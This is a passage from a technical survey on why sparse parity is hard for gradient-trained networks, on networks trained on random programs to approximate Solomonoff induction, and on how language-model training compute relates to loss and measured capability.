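Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all switch settings, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parity rules therefore can't add up to more than 1. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this means a query with tolerance τ can have a noticeable correlation with at most about 1/τ² candidates. At a tolerance of 1%, each query can test about 10,000 candidates, so searching through 15.9 million could take about 1,600 queries. If the rule could use any number of 200 switches,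 the number of queries would have 57 digits.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on a similar result about the gradient itself. Suppose we calculate the gradient of the squared error for every possible rule, at the same weights. The variance across the rules is at most

F² / N,

where N is the number of rules and F limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. When N is 15,890,700, the part of the gradient that depends on the rule is typically smaller than F by a factor of about 4,000 or more. The random error in an average of m examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so reducing it to that level takes roughly 16 million examples.

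Edelman and colleagues' version of the bound includes the size of the network and the length of training. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of updates and m the number of examples used to estimate each gradient. Ignoring logarithms, for at least one of the rules,

chance of learning anything about the rule ≤ 2 · r · T · m / (number of candidate sets).

Calculating a gradient takes roughly r · m operations, so the training compute is approximately r · T · m. In this puzzle, training compute therefore measures search volume. To have a good chance of learning every rule, a network needs about as many operations as there are candidates. This is a small number for six switches out of 50. For 20 out of 200, there are about 1.6 × 10^27 candidates, which exceeds the roughly 10^26 operations in a large modern training run. Elimination needs about 8 million steps for the same problem.

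The bound assumes that the errors in the gradient, though small, take the most misleading values possible, and it can fail without this assumption. As Kim and Suzuki note, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent can solve parity in polynomial time. Their proof uses a specially designed network, so it doesn't imply that ordinary networks can do the same.

### Hidden progress

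In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic comparison of training time with the size of the search. They trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on problems with up to eight connected switches, using fresh random examples at every step. On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the limit for statistical queries. Accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training, then rose abruptly to almost 100%.

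Barak and colleagues found that the networks had been improving all along, although a random search would produce the same kind of curve, with no improvement until it found the right set. The average gradient is slightly larger for connected switches than for the others. For example, if a unit starts by giving 51 switches equal weight and six of them are connected, its average gradient is about 0.00007 for each connected switch and 0.000008 for each of the rest. Training gradually amplifies this difference, but accuracy does not change until the connected switches dominate the unit's output. The networks took about as long as a search through every set, even though they weren't trying sets one by one.

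Barak and colleagues found that training time on larger problems grew faster than their simple power law predicted. With unlimited fresh examples, wider networks did not need fewer training steps.

Later work examines why the signal is so weak. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that a single unit can identify any rule with k connected switches from one gradient, provided the gradient is precise enough. If the gradient is coarse, a network of about n^(k−1) units can still identify the rule from one gradient. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers a tree-shaped network that learns the parity of all n inputs. It has no false minimum where training could get stuck, but from some points the downhill path is almost perfectly flat at first, so it can be of no practical help.

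*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes shortening the delay before sudden learning by making training progress equally fast in every direction. Its tests use two connected switches out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. These problems have about 80,000 to 230,000 candidates, so they provide little evidence about very large searches.

### Width as parallel search

When examples are limited, a wider network can make up for missing data. Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs with 50 to 300 switches, of which three or four were connected. They varied the width of the networks from 10 to 100,000 units and the number of examples from 100 to a million. They trained each combination 50 times for up to 100,000 steps, and counted a run as a success if the network misclassified at most 10% of 10,000 new examples.

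Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. When four of 100 switches were connected and the networks had 2,000 examples, success rates reached 98% at one width, although there are 3.9 million candidate sets. Traditional theory predicts that a larger network will generalize worse from so little data because it has more ways to memorize the examples.

Edelman and colleagues explain the benefit as parallel search. Suppose six of 50 switches control the lamp, and each unit starts out connected to two random switches. The chance that both of a unit's switches are relevant is 1 in 82. For such a unit, the search has to find only four more switches among the other 48, which leaves 194,580 candidates, or 82 times fewer than before. A network of 1,000 units contains about 12 such units.

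A test on a smaller network supports this account. The researchers trained 100 units on a rule with five connected switches out of 50, kept the five units with the largest final weights, and reset their weights to the starting values. These five units learned quickly when trained again, while most groups of five units with new random weights didn't.

A wider network therefore needs less data and time, but widening it doesn't eliminate the work of the search, because each update takes more computation. Edelman and colleagues prove that a network whose width doesn't depend on n needs about n^(k+1) examples, whereas one with about n^k units needs only slightly more than n².

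The number of examples had less regular effects. With barely enough data, networks often memorized the examples long before they generalized. In some cases, adding examples made successful networks fail, and adding many more made them succeed again. Edelman and colleagues didn't explain this pattern, but found it depended on how strongly training shrinks the weights.

### Supervising the steps

Partial results change the problem much more than extra width does. Suppose the training data also include the running result after each connected switch. The first intermediate label matches one of 50 switches, so a learner can find that switch without considering the other five. Each later label depends on the previous label and one more switch, so the learner can find the rest one at a time. Finding all six takes at most 50 + 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 = 285 comparisons instead of a search through 15.9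 million sets.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave the first proof that supervision on intermediate steps can make an unlearnable problem learnable for a neural network. They extended the result to every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently from inputs and final answers alone.

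Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a simplified transformer and tested it on 64 switches. In their hardest case, 32 were connected, which gives about 1.8 × 10^18 candidate sets. They split the rule into 31 steps, each combining two earlier values, which leaves fewer than 100,000 pairs to consider across all the steps.

They trained on 100,000 examples in four ways:

- With only the final answer as a label, the network learned nothing.
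- With labels for every step and the correct earlier results as inputs, it solved the problem.
- With the same labels but its own earlier results as inputs, it failed because errors accumulated.
- With its own results and a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked, it succeeded.

Ordinary transformers also benefit from written steps. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, used 100 switches and up to ten million examples. Without written steps, a small transformer failed once four switches were connected. With written steps, it learned rules with 20 to 100 connected switches, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of connected switches.

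They also tried repeating the data. With six connected switches out of 20 and 10,000 examples, most of their transformers learned the rule without written steps when given up to 1,000 passes through the data. With written steps, five passes were enough. A larger training set could again hurt. One transformer succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with a million.

Intermediate labels do reduce the training a network needs, but they shift part of the search to whoever writes them, who must already know which switches are connected. Supervising steps is an efficient way to teach a known procedure, but these results are no reason to expect a network to discover an unknown one as efficiently.

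### When worked solutions are rare

Worked solutions don't have to be common in the training data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find the parity of 50 bits. Some training sequences gave only the answer, and others also gave the running result after every bit. When a quarter of the sequences included the running results, the transformer's most probable answers were no more accurate than guesses, even after nearly 13 million sequences.

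The transformer had learned the long method but rarely used it. Let p be the share of long sequences. The model cannot predict the short answers, so it gives each of the two possible values a probability of (1 − p)/2. Once it has written a first symbol that fits the long method, it can continue, with weight p, or stop, with weight (1 − p)/2. If it always chooses the more probable option, it continues only when p is above one third. The experiments showed a threshold near that value.

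Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Long answers are always correct, while short ones are correct only half the time. If p is 25%, 100 answers will include, on average, 25 correct long ones and 37.5 correct short ones. Training only on the correct answers raises the share of long answers to 40%, which is above the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very little further training.

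Each such round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones, so a model that starts with one long answer in 1,000 needs about nine rounds. But reinforcement learning only made an existing method more common. The proof requires that worked solutions not be exponentially rare. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning before the model had learned the long method well enough, it sometimes never solved the task.

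*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) addresses longer chains, in which almost every step is the parity of three values. The method reveals part of a worked solution and rewards the model for completing the rest, so the model doesn't have to find a whole chain at once.

### How closely the puzzle resembles natural data

Sparse parity is hard because the switches are random and independent, but slightly different data can make it easy. Suppose each switch is on only 10% of the time, and six are connected. The lamp is then lit 66% of the time when a given connected switch is on and 34% of the time when it is off. An unconnected switch makes no difference. About 500 examples are usually enough to pick out the connected switches one by one.

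The order of the examples can also help. If one switch changes at a time, a change in the lamp shows that the switch just flipped is connected. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) reports that gradient descent can efficiently learn rules with k relevant inputs when the examples follow a random walk of this kind. People and animals usually observe the world in sequence, so independent random examples are a poor model of their experience.

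Natural inputs also tend to be redundant. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) trains networks on a parity of three variables hidden behind groups of related inputs. The networks needed more examples as a noise parameter approached one half. The paper also includes a task with real data, predicting a cell's type from the activity of its genes.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether wider networks do better on 16 real tabular data sets, from fields such as finance, health care and physics. Like the lamp puzzle, such tables often contain many irrelevant columns and follow rules whose result changes abruptly when a single value changes. Wider networks nearly always did better, especially on small samples, and starting each unit with only a few connections sometimes helped. In some cases, the networks beat random forests, a standard method for tables.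 The results fit the idea of parallel search, but the researchers called the comparison preliminary and didn't show that the networks solved these tasks by finding lucky units.

The evidence that written steps help outside the puzzle is more direct. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on intermediate calculations raised accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%. Tsilivis and colleagues trained Llama language models on a mixture of short and long solutions to mathematics problems and found the same pattern as in their parity experiments, though they had constructed the mixture themselves. Wen and colleagues' evidence from school mathematics is weaker. They found that a language model's attention focused on fewer earlier words when the text included worked solutions, but they didn't measure how much faster a model learns from such text.

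These differences limit what the puzzle implies for the compute claim. In sparse parity, one more connected switch can multiply the necessary training compute several times, because the learner's predictions don't improve until it has found the full rule. In ordinary text, a learner that knows only which words are common predicts better than chance, and each further regularity it learns reduces its error.

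## Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

A researcher can put a preference for short programs into a network's training data instead of relying on the network's design. Random programs generate the training sequences, and the network learns to predict each next symbol. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so their patterns dominate the data. If training succeeds, the network can predict new sequences with a fixed amount of computation per symbol, without searching through programs.

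### Why the best predictor averages over its sources

Suppose each training sequence comes from a source ν, chosen with probability w_ν. A source could be a coin, a program or an author. Across all the sources, a sequence x has probability

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(x).

A predictor ρ that gives x the probability ρ(x) loses log₂(1/ρ(x)) bits on it. Its average loss splits into two terms:

Σ ξ(x) · log₂(1/ρ(x)) = Σ ξ(x) · log₂(1/ξ(x)) + Σ ξ(x) · log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)).

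The first term on the right doesn't depend on the predictor. The second is the relative entropy between ξ and ρ, which is zero if ρ equals ξ and positive otherwise. The predictor with the lowest average loss is therefore ξ itself. Dividing ξ(xa) by ξ(x) gives its prediction that the symbol a comes next:

ξ(a | x) = Σ w_ν(x) · ν(a | x), where w_ν(x) = w_ν · ν(x) / ξ(x).

This is an average of the sources' own predictions, with the weights that Bayes' rule gives them after x.

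For example, suppose a fair coin produces 800 of 1,600 training sequences and a coin with two heads produces the other 800. All 800 sequences from the two-headed coin begin with three heads, as do about 100 of those from the fair coin. About 850 of these 900 sequences continue with a fourth head, so a network that minimises its loss predicts heads with probability 850/900, or about 94%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, but the network learns it from the sequences alone, without being given the two coins as hypotheses.

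Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe this as amortised prediction. Training stores in the network's weights a method for adapting to any of the sources. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it reads, which researchers call in-context learning. If the sources include every computable one, with prior weights close to 2^(−K), the best predictor is Solomonoff's.

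### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They generated programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, loop, or print. Their sampler picked each instruction at random and ignored unmatched loop brackets, so every program could run. Each program had 200 memory cells and stopped after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. Each symbol was one of 17 numbers.

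These limits make the prior computable. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the frequencies in such data approach Solomonoff's prior as the limits and the number of samples grow. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the sampler can favor some instructions and still produce a universal prior, as long as every program has some chance of selection. Favoring some instructions is useful in practice because only about 0.02% of programs produced something other than a regular pattern. A sampler that imitated those programs raised the share to 2.5%, but the published experiments used the original sampler.

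The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes each. The networks included transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The largest transformer had six layers. Each training run used 64 million sequences.

Nobody can compute the ideal predictor for random programs, so the clearest test used simpler sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. A known algorithm calculates the exact Bayesian average for these sources. After training on them, the large transformer matched this average on 6,000 new sequences, and the large LSTM came close. This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that averages over its sources as the derivation requires.

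The evidence is weaker for data generated by programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, which they calculated from the program behind each sequence after removing its useless instructions. For a ten-instruction program, the limit is about 28 bits. All the networks had a loss below the limit, without seeing the programs. But the limit is based on only one program per sequence, while the ideal predictor adds up the weights of every program with the same output. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the limit loose, and the networks could beat it and still be far from the ideal.

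Solomonoff's predictor keeps its guarantee however long a sequence runs. When the networks were tested on sequences longer than the 256 symbols used in training, however, the transformers' predictions became much worse soon after the 256th symbol. Their errors were often ten times those of the other networks, among which LSTMs performed best.

Bigger networks predicted better throughout, as the researchers had expected. A network needs width to simulate many programs in parallel and depth to simulate their steps in sequence. The six-layer transformer can't carry out 1,000 steps one at a time, so it needs shortcuts. One such shortcut lets a transformer simulate a machine with a fixed number of states over T symbols using only about log T layers.

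Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the program-trained networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers, without further training. The transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing, which shows that some patterns carry over but is far from general problem-solving.

Ebtekar and colleagues mention related work from 2026 in which Shaw and colleagues train a network to approximate the minimum description length principle. This principle selects one hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. The selected hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data using it. For example, a 40-bit rule that leaves 25 bits of data to encode (65 bits in total) beats a 20-bit rule that leaves 50 (70 bits in total).

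### What synthetic data can't explain

The derivation compares average losses over all the sequences that the sources could produce, but real training uses a finite sample. The predictor with the lowest loss on that sample copies the sample's frequencies, so it has none to copy after an opening that never occurred in training.

With 17 symbols, there are about 410 million possible openings of seven symbols. A training set of 64 million sequences can contain less than a sixth of them, so most never appear in training. When a network predicts well after a new opening, its design and gradient descent must have led it to one way of extending the training sample rather than another. Synthetic data alone therefore can't explain generalization to unseen inputs, just as earlier puzzles couldn't supply the missing bias in the No Free Lunch argument.

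Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that inductive bias matters when data are finite, but they don't address the theory behind it. They cite evidence that randomly chosen networks tend to compute simple functions. Their experiments measure the combined effect of the program data and the network's bias, so they can't replace the experiments on parameter volume.

Training on synthetic data also doesn't show whether anything in the world resembles the output of random programs. Researchers can find out only by testing the networks on natural data.

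### A generator that adapts to the learner

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They also replaced the fixed sampler with a second network, the generator. The generator and the learner both start with random weights. In each round, the generator writes programs in a minimal language, a computer runs them, and the learner trains on the output. The generator then receives a reward for each program.

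Cowsik and colleagues compared the learner's current weights with its weights halfway through the training so far. They gave a program a high reward if training on its output would push the weights strongly along the line of this recent movement. Material that the learner has mastered hardly changes the weights, and random bytes push them in unrelated directions. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because a program can make its output difficult just by adding random bytes. The researchers chose their reward after trying several at small scale, and they also penalised the generator for moving too far from the fixed prior.

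The table shows the loss in bits per byte for million-parameter learners that never trained on natural data. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. The DNA data use only eight symbols, so assigning equal probability to those gives a loss of 3.

| Test data | Adaptive generator | Same method, rewards shuffled | Fixed random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
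| C source code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |

Learners trained on fixed random programs predicted text and code hardly better than guessing, although those programs came from the same language as the adaptive generator's. Using an adaptive generator therefore made a large difference. But most of the gain on text, code, melodies and DNA remained when the researchers assigned the rewards to the wrong programs, so the link between reward and learning progress explains only part of the improvement. These comparisons don't isolate the cause of the rest.

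The absolute results for text are modest. A predictor that used only the frequency of each character in English would need about 4.5 to 5 bits per byte, fewer than the 5.34 in the table. But the learner has to infer even these frequencies from the text it is given.

The generator also found structured sequences far sooner than blind sampling from the fixed prior did. Within 512 rounds, the saved programs included some that printed Fibonacci numbers, powers, and quadratic and cubic sequences, all with numbers that wrap around after 255. The researchers drew 164 million programs from the fixed prior, equivalent to more than 100,000 rounds, and found none of these four kinds. They estimate that blind sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find the first example of each, over 100 times as long. Both methods searched the same space of programs, so the generator searched it more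 efficiently.

Larger learners and longer training improved the results steadily. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the loss on each kind of data with a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the compute spent and E is a floor that more compute can't lower. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the compute removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values for networks that train directly on text run from 0.048 to 0.099. This doesn't make random programs a better source of training data than text. Each curve has its own floor, and the theory that Cowsik and colleagues offer implies a higher floor for a learner that never sees natural data.

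The researchers explain the results by distinguishing universal structure, such as copying, recursion and nesting, from contingent information about a particular world. Computation can generate more universal structure, but random programs can't teach a network facts such as the capital of France. If this is right, compute can replace data only for the part of prediction that depends on structure common to many sources. The similar exponents fit this explanation but don't establish it, and the researchers propose it cautiously.

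Tests of in-context learning give better evidence that the learner acquired general methods. In one task, the prompt lists pairs of numbers with their sums, which wrap around after 255, and the learner must complete a new sum. At first it guessed common values and copied earlier numbers. After about four examples it added the last four binary digits correctly, and by eight it added the first four correctly too. It also reached nearly 100% accuracy at reversing strings and looking up pairs in a list. Networks trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of learning any of the six tasks from examples.

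The choice of sources still matters. A third group of networks was trained on artificial grammars, which produce nested phrases somewhat like those in language. These networks predicted text and code better than the self-play networks did, but they did worse on images, music and speech. No Free Lunch would lead us to expect this trade-off from a bias towards language.

Self-play can also reduce the amount of data that ordinary training needs afterwards. A network with 24.4 million parameters needed 421 million tokens of image data after self-play, compared with 588 million from random weights. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. The difference in final loss was much smaller, and the comparison leaves out the compute used for self-play. This was the largest network Cowsik and colleagues tested. They chose some training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA,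 so the settings, though not the weights, could have adapted slightly to those two kinds of data.

### Small average errors and rare sources

No network reaches the ideal exactly, so Li and Teng asked how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives a small error. They measure the error by η, the number of bits by which a predictor's average loss on a whole sequence exceeds that of ξ. For a source with weight w in the training mixture, they prove that

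total squared error ≤ ln 2 · (√(log₂(1/w)) + √(η/w))².

If η is zero, this is the classical limit of ln(1/w). Otherwise, the limit can be much higher for a rare source, because the formula divides η by w.

Suppose a source always prints the same endless sequence of bits and supplies one training sequence in a million. Together, the other sources produce the opening of that sequence just as often, so the opening occurs in one training sequence in 500,000. Suppose also that a predictor matches the ideal everywhere except for the 5,000 predictions that follow this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each.

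Each of the 5,000 changed predictions adds at most one bit to the loss, and only one sequence in 500,000 contains them. The average loss therefore rises by at most 5,000/500,000, or 0.01 bits per sequence, which would be hard to detect in a test on typical data. But on the rare source, each changed prediction adds 0.5 to the squared error, or 2,500 in total. The ideal predictor's total on that source is at most 14. The upper bound from Li and Teng's formula is about 7,600.

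They also prove that, averaged over sources in proportion to their weights, the squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most ln 2 · η, which is 0.007 here. A predictor can therefore have excellent average results but very poor results on particular tasks.

Under the universal prior, w is about 2^(−K(μ)) for a source μ, so the limit on the total squared error is of order

K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ).

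Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources, some predictor within η of the ideal has an error of this size. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, η would have to be below about 10^(−28) bits to keep the second term as small as the first. A trained network avoids the exponential running time of Levin's search, but to keep Solomonoff's guarantee, its precision must grow exponentially with the complexity of the source.

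Complex sources are a problem because training is unlikely to sample the programs that produce them. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, any particular sequence of ten opening instructions had about a one in five chance of appearing among the 64 million sampled programs. For 20 instructions, the chance was about one in a billion. Training can't search in advance through programs it never samples, so the network has to generalize from the sampled ones.

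However, the theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a predictor with a small average error can fail on a rare source, but it does not show that gradient descent tends to produce such a predictor. A network's errors may be much smaller if rare sources share patterns with common ones.

Developers can protect an important task by giving it a larger share of the training data. If the source in the example supplied 1% of the sequences and η stayed at 0.01, the limit on its total squared error would fall from about 7,600 to 9. By the same analysis, the choice of universal computer matters more for an approximate predictor than for the ideal one. If switching computers takes a c-bit interpreter, the approximate predictor's average error can include a term of up to 4^c · η in addition to the ideal predictor's term of order c. When c is 20, 4^c is about a trillion.

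### Do ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Ordinary language models train on text rather than on the output of random programs. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue that these models still approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model can compress a text x into a code whose length in bits is close to the model's loss on x, and can later recover x from that code. The code, together with a count of decoding steps and a random seed for continuing the text, forms a program whose output begins with x.

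Wan and Mei add up the weights of all such programs, one for each seed, and call the total M̄(x). These are only some of the programs that produce x, so M̄(x) can't exceed Solomonoff's M(x). As training lowers the loss, the codes get shorter and M̄(x) rises towards M(x). By their calculation, the next-symbol predictions that M̄ implies match the model's own, apart from a factor that disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

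The construction gives a valid lower bound on M(x), but it proves much less than the paper's title suggests. It works for any computable predictor, including one that gives every symbol the same probability, and it puts no limit on the gap between M̄ and M. It also builds the model's weights into the universal computer, so billions of numbers add nothing to the length of the programs. Sterkenburg objected to this freedom in choosing the computer.

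Wan and Mei's experiments don't settle the question either. They chose worked examples for a model's prompt and found that examples on which the model was less confident improved its accuracy at tasks such as detecting spam. Choosing such examples may be useful, but it could work just as well if language models had nothing to do with Solomonoff induction.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reply that training to predict the next token only fits the probabilities in the training data and doesn't weight programs by their length. They accept that a language model may learn program-like procedures, but deny that the training objective itself amounts to Solomonoff induction.

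The averaging derivation supports them on this point. A model that minimises its loss on human text approaches an average over the sources of that text, weighted by how much text each source contributes. These weights would match Solomonoff's prior only if a source's share of the text fell with its complexity at the rate the prior requires. In-context learning could still be a sign of a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction, as Grau-Moya and colleagues more modestly suggest.

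Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on strings of digits generated by a known set of almost 178,000 programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. By dominance, a mixture that gives this code a weight of 10% can fall at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the 3.32-bit limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further back.

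These results rule out a mixture that gives the counting code a weight of 10%, but the researchers chose that weight. A deficit of 7 to 13 bits would fit a mixture that gives the code a weight between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192. For Solomonoff's own predictor, the only guarantee is that the deficit won't exceed the length of the shortest program for the code, which could be more than 13 bits. The models whose deficits kept growing are harder to reconcile with a fixed bound, though 256 symbols are too few to rule out a large one.

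The test also leaves out the strongest current systems. Zenil and colleagues write that frontier developers have adopted neurosymbolic approaches, which combine neural networks with explicit models such as programs, in systems such as Fable and Astra. The researchers no longer regard these systems as purely statistical and consider them better, though still limited, candidates for higher forms of induction.

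## Training compute and performance in large language models

Nobody knows which programs, if any, could have generated human writing, so researchers can't compare a language model with the ideal predictor for its training text. But they can measure how its loss on new text changes as they give it more parameters (weights), text and compute. The loss falls so regularly that developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to plan much larger models. According to *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online textbook, developers will commit a year's use of a computing cluster based on such a curve.

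### The scaling formula

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss follows a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. Ten times the compute should pay for a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice two years later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the formula

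L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of seeing too little text. Training takes about 6 · N · D operations.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published graph and found that the original values didn't fit the data well. Their fit, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, has E = 1.82 nats, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The table applies this fit to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team trained to test their advice, and to hypothetical models with ten and a hundred times its compute.

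| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss (nats) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.053 nats per token, or 0.076 bits. Over a typical passage of 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 76 bits, so the larger model gives the passage a probability about 10^23 times as high.

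The floor is the least certain part of the formula. It depends on the kind of text and on how the developer divides that text into tokens, and nobody has trained a model that comes close enough to the floor for researchers to observe it directly.

### Loss as a code length

Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress text. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the actual token's segment. It then divides that segment among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last segment has a length of 1/64. Six binary digits, or at most two more, are enough to specify a number inside it. The decoder runs the same model, divides the line in the same way and reads off the tokens whose segments contain that number. The length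 of the code for any text is therefore within two bits of the model's total loss on that text, measured in bits.

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used language models to compress data in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Chinchilla, which had been trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, achieved 58.5% and 30.3%. But these figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs to decompress the data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so when its size is included, it can't save any space on a one-gigabyte file.

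A sender can avoid transmitting the weights by sending the training program instead. Sender and receiver start with the same random network. The sender encodes a batch of text with the current network, trains the network on that batch and moves on to the next. The receiver decodes each batch, repeats the training and ends up with the same trained network. The message consists of a short program and the encoded text, whose length is the sum of the losses during training. A network that learns quickly therefore compresses its training text better than one that reaches the same final loss slowly.

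A training run is thus a fairly short description of its own data, and the length of that description is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. As with Wan and Mei's construction, the bound holds for any predictor and does not establish how much shorter the best description would be.

### From loss to ability

Better compression usually goes with higher test scores. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public language models on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits each model needed to encode each character of new text. The correlation between this figure and the average score was about −0.95. Larger training runs improve both quantities, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The study concentrated on base models, which had only learned to predict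 text, whereas developers now further train their models with reinforcement learning to solve problems and follow instructions.

Researchers have since built broader measures of ability, because any one test soon becomes too easy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and tests on one scale, and that a model needs results on only some of the tests. A model's chance of success on a test depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. The units depend on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

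A general capability score can link training compute to results on particular tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares predicting a test score directly from training compute with predicting a general score first and deriving the test score from it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses thousands of public models to estimate the score a developer can reliably reach on each test with a given amount of compute. The best reachable score follows an S-shaped curve, which stayed the same over time for most tests, with mathematical reasoning as the main exception. Below the curve, models trained with the same compute can differ greatly, largely because of what their developers do after the first stage of training.

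The largest gaps between loss and ability appear in data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November and December 2026. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test data | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
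| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points at nearly the same loss, and GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. These comparisons show that loss after the first stage of training misses a large part of the ability gained from compute, but not that ability is independent of compute, since reinforcement learning uses compute too.

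Improvements in loss and ability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed during those years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

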